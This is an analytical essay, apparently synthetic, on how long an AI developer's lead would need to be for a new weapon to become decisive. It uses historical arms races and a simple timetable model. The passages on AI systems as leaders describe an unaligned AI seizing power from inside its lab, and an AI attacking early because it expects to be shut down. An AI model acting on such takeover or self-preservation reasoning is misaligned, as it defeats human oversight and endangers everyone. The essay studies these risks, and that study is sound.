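# How large an AI lead would make a new technology decisive

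## The question and its terms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Most arguments about whether the first developer of very capable AI could end up ruling everyone else now use the phrase. In one common version, the most capable AI designs a decisive technology, meaning one whose use settles a conflict for good before the other side can counter it. But the other side will have AI too, perhaps only a few months behind, and how long the lead would have to be is much less clear than the rest of the argument.

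Suppose that the leader, the actor with the most capable AI, has a system that works out how to find every missile-carrying submarine at sea. Those submarines let a nuclear state strike back after it has lost its other weapons, so anyone who could sink them all in an afternoon might be able to dictate terms. The other AI developers, the followers, have systems a few months weaker. The discovery alone may not be decisive, because the leader still has to field the technology, which means producing and deploying enough sensors, and the followers' AI may meanwhile find the same method or a way to thwart it. A countermeasure is anything that stops the weapon from settling the conflict, such as quieter submarines, missiles on trucks, or a threat to retaliate by other means. The defenders are the people who need the countermeasure, and many of them live in countries that develop no AI. Cost also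 matters. If a dollar of decoys cancels ten dollars of sensors, the discovery gives the leader little advantage. The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defense.

How large a lead would be decisive is a different question from whether a superintelligence would win in today's world. Many people on both sides of the dispute would expect a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, to win if it appeared tomorrow and the world otherwise had only today's tools. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, includes a guess that even Paul Christiano, the AI researcher usually associated with the skeptical view, would agree. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) reports that skeptics he has argued with think this scenario assumes the wrong world.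 They say that by the time anyone has such a system, the others will be going through the same rapid improvement, and the world as a whole will improve faster than any one project in it.

The argument is that a superintelligence could defeat a world like today's, the leader will have a superintelligence, and therefore the leader could defeat the world. This assumes that the world the leader faces will resemble today's in the respects that matter, which would be false if followers had AI a few months behind the leader's. The conclusion could still be true, because AI that is a few months weaker may give no real protection against AI that is a few months stronger. But evidence about AI against unaided people can't establish that, because it is a claim about the difference between two AI systems.

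Eric Drexler, a researcher quoted on Issawiki, finds it extremely implausible that humanity will encounter high-level AI without first encountering AI that is already potentially decisive in the hands of ingenious, well-resourced people. This counts against the idea that the world would be unprepared. But it only partly supports the skeptic, because on Drexler's account a clever group of people might gain the first dangerous lead early, using a system well short of superintelligence.

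### Two measures of a lead

A clock-time lead, which is a lag from the follower's side, is how many months or years the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment. If a girl will need two years to reach her brother's present height, and he is nine centimeters taller today, his lead is two years in clock time and nine centimeters in height. When the pace of growth changes, the same clock-time lead can correspond to a different capability lead. Two years can mean a few centimeters in one period of childhood and a good deal more during a growth spurt.

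There are several ways to measure a lead in AI capability. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Another is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A third is the number of discoveries the leader has made and kept private. None of these measures military strength, and working out how much military strength a given lead provides is a large part of the problem.

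Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects his earlier confusion of the two measures, clock time and capability. He illustrates the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. Both measures matter for a decisive technology. Clock time determines how soon the followers could repeat the leader's discovery by their own efforts, while capability determines how good an AI they can immediately put to work on a defense.

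AI developers do not progress independently of one another. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date, and capabilities at the frontier tend to spread through publication, copying, sale, theft or independent discovery. This process is called diffusion. An open-weight model diffuses as soon as its developer posts it, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one, lets a follower gain capability from a product that the leader sells. Followers can also add effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. For example, doubling both the number of chips and the efficiency of the algorithm quadruples effective compute.

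### Bostrom's argument from the speed of takeoff

Bostrom's argument about how many contenders there will be depends on the speed of "takeoff", which Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe as the time between the first AI near human level and one that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* sets out the three speeds Bostrom distinguishes: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Takeoff could be fast if there is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI and progress becomes much faster.

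*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarizes chapter 5 of the book, which compares the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects. Based on a table of past technology races, that gap is a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, and will be far ahead of the rest. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will gain a decisive lead. A moderate takeoff lasts about as long as the gap, so either outcome is possible.

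To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a takeoff consists of nine doublings of capability (a 512-fold increase) and the second project starts six months after the first.

| Length of takeoff | Doublings the follower has had when the leader finishes | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0 | 512 |
| Nine months | 3 | 64 |
| Ten years | about 8.5 | about 1.4 |

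While both projects are growing at the same rate, the ratio between them is 2^(L/d), where L is the lag and d the doubling time. In the nine-month case, both projects are in takeoff together for three months, and the follower is still far behind at the end. This fits a possibility KatjaGrace draws from the chapter, that a project that starts just behind the leader may remain far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The table assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader and that capability is a single quantity. Bostrom allows for complications of this kind. According to the summary, the gap also depends on the diffusion of ideas, on whether governments regulate or expropriate the winnings, on how easy it is to stay ahead once far enough ahead, and on whether AI can solve a project's problems of loyalty.

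Even if all of that is granted, the argument shows only that a project would be far ahead in intelligence, while the definition requires world domination. According to the summary, a project gets the advantage if the gap is "big enough", but the summary doesn't specify how big that is. *The polarity problem*, a draft on whether one AI system will control the future (a unipolar outcome) or several will share it (a multipolar one), instead compares the lag with how quickly the first power-seeking system accrues power. This seems the better comparison, because a project could complete its takeoff in a week and then spend two years getting sensors into the sea. Followers six months behind would complete their own takeoffs during that time.

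### Christiano's position and what he concedes

Christiano put the opposing case in a guest contribution to the same reading group. He observes that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, stay within a country or coalition. A small group with a technological advantage will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the advantage is large enough to outweigh its smaller size. The group will normally sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more the more widely its owner can deploy it. War makes selling to an enemy less appealing, but coalitions then form and share technology among their members until at most a handful of factions remain. So anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive strategic advantage needs to explain why AI is an unusual technology.

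In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would amount to ten trillion dollars, which he calls only a modest fraction of total output; a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. One commenter objected that the team might only need to match a targeted fraction of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and that it could steal instead of producing. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world, and that governments would more likely seize an economically dominant firm's assets than let it seize theirs.

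I think the commenter has a point about the measure, if not about the theft. A method of finding submarines could be decisive even if the country that had it did not outproduce its rivals.

Still, Christiano's arithmetic correctly implies that a small leader would need some particular invention to make up for its lack of size.

By 2019 the view had a shorter form, which Kokotajlo, who argues against it, paraphrases as the claim that other projects and other AIs will be "only slightly less powerful" than the front-runner, and that coalitions will act to counterbalance it. He says proponents often cite Christiano. The first part of the claim does not follow from a short lag in clock time, because a follower can be close behind and still be much less powerful, as the nine-month takeoff shows. Against the second part, Kokotajlo argues that coalitions to share AI research are harder to form than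 trade embargoes, since such research depends on rare individuals who talk face to face. He also says that a successful coalition is just another project, which could then hold the decisive advantage itself. This second reply is weaker, because defenders who band together and outmatch the leader have achieved their aim, even if the few people in charge of the coalition's AI then become a worry themselves.

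Christiano has never denied that a lead in AI can be decisive. In the 2014 discussion he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He went further in a later exchange, which Kokotajlo quotes in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. There he wrote that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this will tend to happen over shorter and shorter times if economic and technological progress accelerates. Given this concession, his objection still applies to companies and other small groups, but for large states the remaining dispute is about how long the lead must last.

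### Companies, states and AI systems as leaders

A company starts from the worst position of any candidate. It has no army, owns a sliver of the world's productive capacity, and operates under a government that can tax it, nationalize it or take its computers, so it would need the longest lead if it had to win by growth or open force. Kokotajlo thinks the danger is different. He imagines a corporation taking over the US government through technology-enhanced lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", usually after AIs that it built or bought have taken over the corporation. Then the company's small size matters much less, and its lead has to last only until it controls a state. He also guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage, but he doesn't show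 how he derived the figure.

A large state already has the factories, armed forces and intelligence services that a company lacks, so it needs far less from its AI. But its likely opponents have them too, and some have nuclear weapons. Writers who have states in mind often use a less demanding standard than Bostrom's. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of "robust military superiority", and RAND, an American research organization, asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence becomes durable economic dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, illustrates a decisive lead with the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition some 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology crushed the Iraqi army. A lead large enough to defeat one regional power may be far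 too small to dominate the world.

The remaining candidate is an AI that acts for itself. Kokotajlo fears this case most. He thinks an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its developers', might take over the world from inside the leading project, whereas humans with a well-behaved AI might decline to use the same power. Such a system has no legal claim to factories or soldiers, and the people defending against it include those who built it. Ability alone is also not enough. KatjaGrace points out that the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without conferring a decisive strategic advantage, if different parties control different copies.

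An AI might also need a shorter lead because it might be more willing to gamble. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence is more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to set up a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems, partly because of their different attitudes to risk. A commenter in the reading group gives the example of a United States with a 50 percent chance of global hegemony and a 50 percent chance of destruction. It would probably have held back, but an AI without that aversion to risk might go ahead. A cautious government would want a lead long enough to make success nearly certain, while an AI that expects its developers to shut it down next month might attack with a much shorter one.

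## A timetable for judging whether a lead is long enough

People usually estimate the required lead in months. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in frontier capabilities, and that a lead that large by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". Whether either lead would be decisive depends on how long the leader needs to turn its AI into a working weapon and how long the others need to stop it.

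The timetable below puts these durations on one calendar. Time zero is the day the leader's AI can first design the weapon. The timetable is simple bookkeeping and does not come from a published model. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The leader's time to field the weapon, counted from time zero |
| W | How long the leader must use the weapon before the result becomes irreversible |
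| L | The followers' clock-time lag |
| g | The time the defenders save if the countermeasure needs less capable AI than the weapon |
| S | The date when the defenders learn what to prepare for |
| D | The defenders' time to field the countermeasure |

In the submarine example, the leader spends B months designing, building and laying its sensors, then W months finding and sinking submarines until the other side can't recover. The conflict is over at B + W. The defenders can't start on a countermeasure until they have AI good enough to design one and also know what they are designing it against. If quieter submarines take AI just as good as the sensors did, the followers will have it L months after time zero. If they take less, it arrives g months sooner, at L − g. The defenders learn about the sensors at S. They start work on the later of these two dates and finish D months afterwards. So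 the weapon is decisive only if

B + W < (the later of L − g and S) + D.

Where the defenders' AI is what holds them up, L − g is the later date, and the condition becomes

L > B + W + g − D.

The lead must cover all the time the leader needs, plus any time the defenders save because their task is easier, minus the time the defenders would spend on fielding in any case.

W is easy to forget because people can mistake having a working weapon for having won. An article in Lawfare argues that the only way to win a lasting victory in a superpower arms race is to use the advantage to disable the competitor permanently, for example by conquest, which takes time. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) similarly argues that even a sufficient gap between AI systems may have to last for a while before it takes effect.

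S depends on secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that agree to slow down, and includes a delay before rivals can observe what a firm has developed internally. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Defenders who develop no AI may have to wait longer than L, since they need a follower that will let them use its system.

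### Worked cases

All durations here are in months.

| Case | B | W | D | g | S | Lead must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Weaker AI can design the countermeasure | 12 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Weapon takes three years to field | 36 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 31 |
| Weapon takes two months to field | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | No lead needed |
| Countermeasure takes 15 months to field | 12 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 3 | No lead needed |

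In the starting case, the conflict is over at month 13. The defenders need six months, so they must begin by month 7. They have known about the sensors since month 3, so only a lack of capable AI can make them late. If their AI lags by six months, they finish in month 12, a month early, but a lag of eight months delays them until month 14, which is too late to save the submarines.

If quieter submarines need AI three months less advanced than the sensors do, the defenders can begin three months earlier for any given lag, and the leader needs a lead of more than 10 months. If the sensors instead take three years to field, the conflict ends in month 37 and the lead must exceed 31 months. Even a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's range, would fall seven months short.

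If the leader can field the weapon in two months, it has won by month 3, just as the defenders find out what they are facing. An earlier warning would not have helped, since they need six months to respond even if they start at time zero. A countermeasure that takes 15 months would likewise be too late against a weapon that wins in 13. In both cases the weapon is decisive even if the followers' AI is as good as the leader's. But followers with equally good AI could build the weapon too, so the advantage goes to whoever decides to build it first.

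Secrecy can also take the place of a lead. If the leader in the starting case hides its sensors until month 8, the defenders finish in month 14 no matter how good their AI is.

The lead required therefore varies from case to case. Seven months is enough in the starting case but much too little if the weapon takes three years, and in some cases no lead is necessary. Any claim that a six-month lead would or wouldn't be decisive depends on an assumption about how fast people can build things.

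### What the timetable leaves out

Real defenses arrive in pieces, but the timetable treats the defense as absent until a certain date and complete afterwards. If a navy has quieted a third of its submarines by month 13, the leader can sink the rest and still face an enemy able to strike back. D should therefore be the time needed to protect enough submarines to retaliate, which may be far fewer than all of them. Defenders can already threaten to retaliate with weapons the leader can't reach, and this countermeasure doesn't require waiting for better AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accordingly makes the ability to undermine nuclear retaliation a condition of any decisive military advantage.

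The leader's AI also keeps improving after time zero. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how rising efficiency brings a given capability within reach of smaller developers while giving larger ones access to substantially better performance. By the time the defenders have quieter submarines, the leader may have a sensor that doesn't rely on sound. The timetable could be rerun for each new weapon, and the leader would need to win only one of these races. But *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that a contest of measures and countermeasures, perhaps with weapons and tactics nobody yet knows, would make war a greater gamble. A leader who can't tell which of its weapons will work may not dare to use any.

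I think the most serious omission is how B and D depend on the quality of each side's AI. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and nations with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly. If so, a longer lead makes the defenders both start later and work more slowly. Suppose that in the starting case each month of lead adds half a month to D. The defenders then finish at L + 6 + L/2, and the leader needs a lead of a little under five months instead of seven. If the leader's better AI also shortened B, the necessary lead would be shorter still.

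### Published models of the same kind

Winn Schwartau introduced part of this inequality to computer security in 1999 as Time Based Security. His rule is that a system is safe if its protection holds for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. He explains it with the robbery of a jewelry store, where an alarm and a police car that together take about two minutes are no use if the thieves can finish in one. Protection time corresponds to B + W, detection time to S and reaction time to D. The rule has no term for L because the police already know how to stop a robbery.

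*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) turns Schwartau's idea into a game between an attacker and a defender. It opens with an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and told ground control he had done so. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss fighter escort, because the Swiss Air Force didn't operate before eight. The Swiss had better aircraft and early warning, but they reacted too slowly for either to help.

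The paper also takes real timings from a public database of data breaches. Among 150 malware and hacking incidents with an exact discovery time, victims took an average of 198 days to notice the attack. Only five incidents had an exact time for the data theft, which took from two days to two months. In the four of these that also had an exact discovery time, the thieves had the data before the victim noticed. The paper calls the timing data insufficient. But if S alone is longer than B + W, the quality of the defenders' AI doesn't matter.

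Nuclear inspectors use a similar rule. An International Atomic Energy Agency glossary, quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, sets the time for detecting a diversion of nuclear material at roughly the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into metal components for a bomb. Conversion time excludes moving the material to the conversion facility, assembling the bomb and any later steps. If inspectors detect a diversion as late as the rule allows, governments therefore have only about as long to respond as those other steps take. The rule compares S with part of B and makes no explicit allowance for D.

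*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the RAND study of durable economic dominance, models one economic bloc with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and follows the income gap between it and a rival for 20 years. About a fifth of the 4,000 simulations tended back toward parity whatever the head start, but longer head starts made the divergence more severe. Where capital adjusted quickly, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as its rival in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a 24-month one.

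This result is largely built into the model, so it is weak evidence that the length of a lead hardly affects whether it lasts. In Sytsma's equations, whether a gap eventually grows or shrinks depends on the strength of various feedbacks, especially the rate at which a technological lead reinforces itself, and not on the length of the head start. Sytsma drew that rate evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so in more than 60 percent of draws a technological lead was self-reinforcing from the outset. The model also contains no weapons, so a follower has no deadline for catching up. A follower that catches up in year 15 counts as a success in the model, but in the starting case it would have lost its submarines 14 years earlier.

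The published work closest to this timetable is *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models cheating on an agreement to pause AI development. In the model, a leader and a follower both stop, and the follower secretly starts again. Unless the pause is about to end anyway, the leader keeps its lead only if the time to detect the cheating plus the time to restart its own program is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up.

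Catch-up time can be much longer than the lag. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In the simplest version, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, and the ratio of catch-up time to the original lag is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the follower's initial progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If u is 3.9, copying supplies 80 percent of the initial progress, and a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Neither figure was measured. Gan took the 12 months from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the share of copying from it.

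This matters for L, because the lags we observe come from periods when leaders publish and sell their work. A leader that builds a weapon in secret might do neither. If that ended all copying, the follower in the simple version would close its six-month gap at about a fifth of its former speed, and L would be about 29 months. Theft would shorten L, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current cybersecurity can't prevent states from stealing models.

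Gan also finds that the time to respond shrinks during a pause, even though the capability lead stays the same. The follower keeps adding chips, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Detection within ten months would be soon enough at the start but too late a year later. Even a small delay in responding can greatly shorten how long the agreement lasts. In the main example, the two countries can sustain it until month 18.9, but only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months.

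For two countries with equal AI, however, Gan has to assume how large a lead would be decisive, and how long they can sustain the agreement depends heavily on that assumption. If six months of full-speed progress is decisive, they can never sustain it. If it takes 12 months, they can sustain it until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still wins the race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan acknowledges that the cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it before the race ends. For a weapon, that means the follower must stay ahead for B + W, long enough to field the weapon and make the result irreversible.

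## How long past technological leads lasted and what they achieved

Past arms races give real values for some of the durations in the timetable. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six races between the superpowers over technologies that both sides cared about for military or symbolic reasons. For each race, he gives the year each country succeeded and estimates how many months the second trailed the first.

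| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile, deployed | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
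| Missile with several independently aimed warheads (MIRV) | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Three of the six followers caught up within four months, and the other three took at least three years. The average lag was about 26 months, but no single lag was close to that.

The lags also depend on what counts as catching up, as Bostrom acknowledges in a note. His 36-month lag for the hydrogen bomb ends in 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew most of its power from fusion. It had tested one that used some fusion just nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb. The one-month lag in human spaceflight ends with Alan Shepard's flight in May 1961, which did not orbit the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's flight had completed an orbit, and no American did so until John Glenn, ten months after Gagarin.

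These figures also combine the time the second country needed to learn how to make the device with the time it needed to build it, which the timetable separates. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American program that made the first atomic bombs, but still needed four more years. So a follower can learn the secret early and still be years away from having the weapon. A defender needs only a countermeasure, which may take less time than copying the weapon.

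Leads used to last much longer. Bostrom writes that China kept a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing anyone who revealed the technique or exported silkworms, and that Europeans mastered porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese. He thinks globalization and surveillance may shorten lags further but doubts that lags will vanish, because some projects have better staff or better luck, and a rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

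He suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI, because they need no new physical infrastructure. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Academics published two of its main ideas in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers working for the British government had known them since the early 1970s. Outsiders learned this only later. A list of famous technological races may therefore miss the best-hidden leads.

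### The American nuclear monopoly

Of the six leads, the American monopoly on atomic bombs came closest to offering a chance at world domination. It lasted from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or at least could have achieved one, during those years and for some time afterwards. Yet during the same years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, and it blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949.

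One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count. Gartner's reference table, *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers, more than twice as high for 1947 and 1948.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) |
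|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 549 |

The official figures are given only by year, so the 170 weapons listed for 1949 may include some that the United States made after the Soviet test.

According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), technical trouble in 1946 threatened to close at least part of the Hanford site, which produced the plutonium for American atomic bombs. President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile the following year. The armed forces had only a few bombs and lacked the teams to assemble even those, while defeating the Soviet Union would have required an estimated 400.

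By either count, the stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951, about two years after the monopoly ended. Estimates of the requirement varied. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces put their minimum at 123 bombs and their ideal at 466, which General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, considered excessive. The stockpile did not reach even that minimum until 1949. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the first mass-produced bomb to March of that year, five months before the Soviet test.

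The bombs also had to reach their targets. Fandom's military history wiki counts 46 B-29 bombers that the United States fitted out for atomic bombs, plus another 19. These bombers depended on bases abroad. In April 1950, after the American monopoly had ended, Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, still planned to fly squadrons through staging bases to eight airfields in Britain, picking up bombs at storage sites on the way (Strategic Air Command, 1950). Five bombers bound for Alaska would carry bomb components, and the assembly teams would follow in two transport planes. These movements would take until the fifth day. An enemy that reached the British airfields first could have disrupted the whole plan.

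Three months before the Soviet test, a committee of American officers estimated the effects of a plan to attack 70 Soviet target areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). Assuming that every bomb would arrive, the committee expected the Soviet Union to lose 30 to 40 percent of its industrial capacity, though not permanently, and as many as 2.7 million people to die. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. Most of the population would become more willing to fight, and Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though they would weaken later, mainly for lack of fuel.

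Harmon and colleagues still wanted to use the bombs early, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly and the damage would help other Allied forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly agreed in a draft memorandum, but they considered the psychological forecasts informed opinion at best and expected the Soviet oil industry to suffer more than the average. The estimate means that military planners, nearly four years into the monopoly, did not think they could dictate terms to the Soviet Union by bombing alone. It covers only the opening attacks, so it doesn't imply that the United States would have lost a long war.

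If a decisive attack needed 400 bombs, B in the timetable was about six years, but the Soviet Union caught up in four years. D may have been close to zero, because the Soviet army was already in central Europe and could threaten to overrun the rest of the continent, a countermeasure that required no nuclear knowledge.

### Could a faster build-up have made the monopoly decisive?

Commenters in KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have won by acting sooner. One suggested that it could have attacked Soviet cities in the first year with the few bombs it had, then made more while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that if it lost a few cities, it would more likely have sent troops across the rest of Europe. The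 Department of Energy lists only seven new bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, which supports the second commenter.

Bostrom describes a more plausible course, in which the United States builds up its arsenal as fast as it can. It then threatens to destroy the industry behind any rival's nuclear program, and does so if the threat fails. This might take far fewer than 400 bombs, because the aim is to stop one program rather than defeat a country. Each success would also prolong the monopoly and allow time to make more bombs. But the United States would have had to know where the Soviet program was, and the Soviet army could have moved west in reply to even a small attack.

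Production could grow quickly. The Department of Energy lists 43 new weapons in 1948, 123 in 1949 and 264 in 1950. If the United States had reached every stage three years sooner, it would have had 438 bombs in 1948, while it still had a nuclear monopoly. This calculation only shifts the dates. The trouble at Hanford suggests that enthusiasm alone would not have sped up the program, and the bombers, crews and overseas bases would also have had to be ready sooner.

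Some prominent people wanted the United States to be more willing to use its advantage. Bostrom mentions the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who for a few years seems to have favored threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly thought war was inevitable and asked why the United States shouldn't bomb the Russians that day. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly to an international agency, and no permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. Stalin expected the other side to outvote him and rejected the plan.

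Bostrom lists several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it to take over, including aversion to risk, uncertainty about the result and fear that fellow conspirators will turn on them. The reason he applies to the American nuclear monopoly is that conquering the world by nuclear war would have meant ruinous losses of lives, money and reputation, even while nobody else had the bomb. He thinks a first strike would be much more tempting if one nation had a lead so vast that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. If the prospect of such losses held the United States back, a less destructive weapon might have made much more difference than a few more years with the same bombs.

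The monopoly shows only that four years was too short for a government that built slowly and didn't want another war. A more ruthless government with a larger arsenal might have succeeded in the same time. Even then, the winner would have been a superpower. KatjaGrace found it plausible that America could have dominated this way, but thought it would have been hard for any small group.

### The Gulf War as an example of a decisive lead

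Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness uses the Gulf War of 1991 as an example of a 20-to-30-year technological lead. By his figures, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, if at all. The Iraqis also had time to dig in, which normally means an attacker needs three to five times as many soldiers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He stresses that the losing side could have understood all of this technology.

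The 100-hour ground attack was a small part of the time the victory took. Before it, the coalition spent more than five months moving its forces to the region and then bombed Iraq for over five weeks. A leader that needs to win before its rival has a countermeasure has to count that time too.

*Victory Misunderstood* (1996), by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, argues that the coalition's technology made losses in the 1991 Gulf War so one-sided only because its forces were also much more skilled than Iraq's. Iraqi units made mistakes that left them exposed to that technology. Biddle argues that the same technological lead would have achieved less against an equally skilled army.

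Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and no great power fought on its side. The coalition set out to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years. A lead of 20 to 30 years, combined with a large difference in skill, was thus enough to destroy much of one regional army. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage, but that depends on how much faster technology would advance, and the war provides no evidence about that.

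### Kokotajlo's 30-year claim

Kokotajlo believes that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one state could have taken over the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had an advantage over the whole world of about 1910 roughly equal to a 400-point lead in chess's Elo ratings, which gives a player about a 90 percent chance of winning. He says that he is no historian but feels fairly confident, and he cites no sources for his examples.

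He writes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning roughly that one ship of the new type could defeat the combined fleets of the old. Newer ships surpassed those steamships within a decade or so, and the process continued through the battleship *Dreadnought* and beyond. He also writes that planes 30 years newer than their opponents would win until they ran out of ammunition.

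If the naval example is right, a lead of ten years, rather than 30, could be decisive at sea. But a navy that has sunk every enemy ship still has to land an army and hold the ground. The caveat about ammunition is also more important than it seems, because a squadron of superior planes can win every fight it has ammunition for and still lose its airfield to a larger force.

His colonial examples do involve holding territory. Small, technologically advanced nations repeatedly defeated large empires, and he thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it. But these leads were often much longer than 30 years. Bostrom notes that wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC and reached the Americas only after Columbus. That lead was about five thousand years when Cortés and Pizarro arrived, so their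 victories don't show whether 30 years would have been enough.

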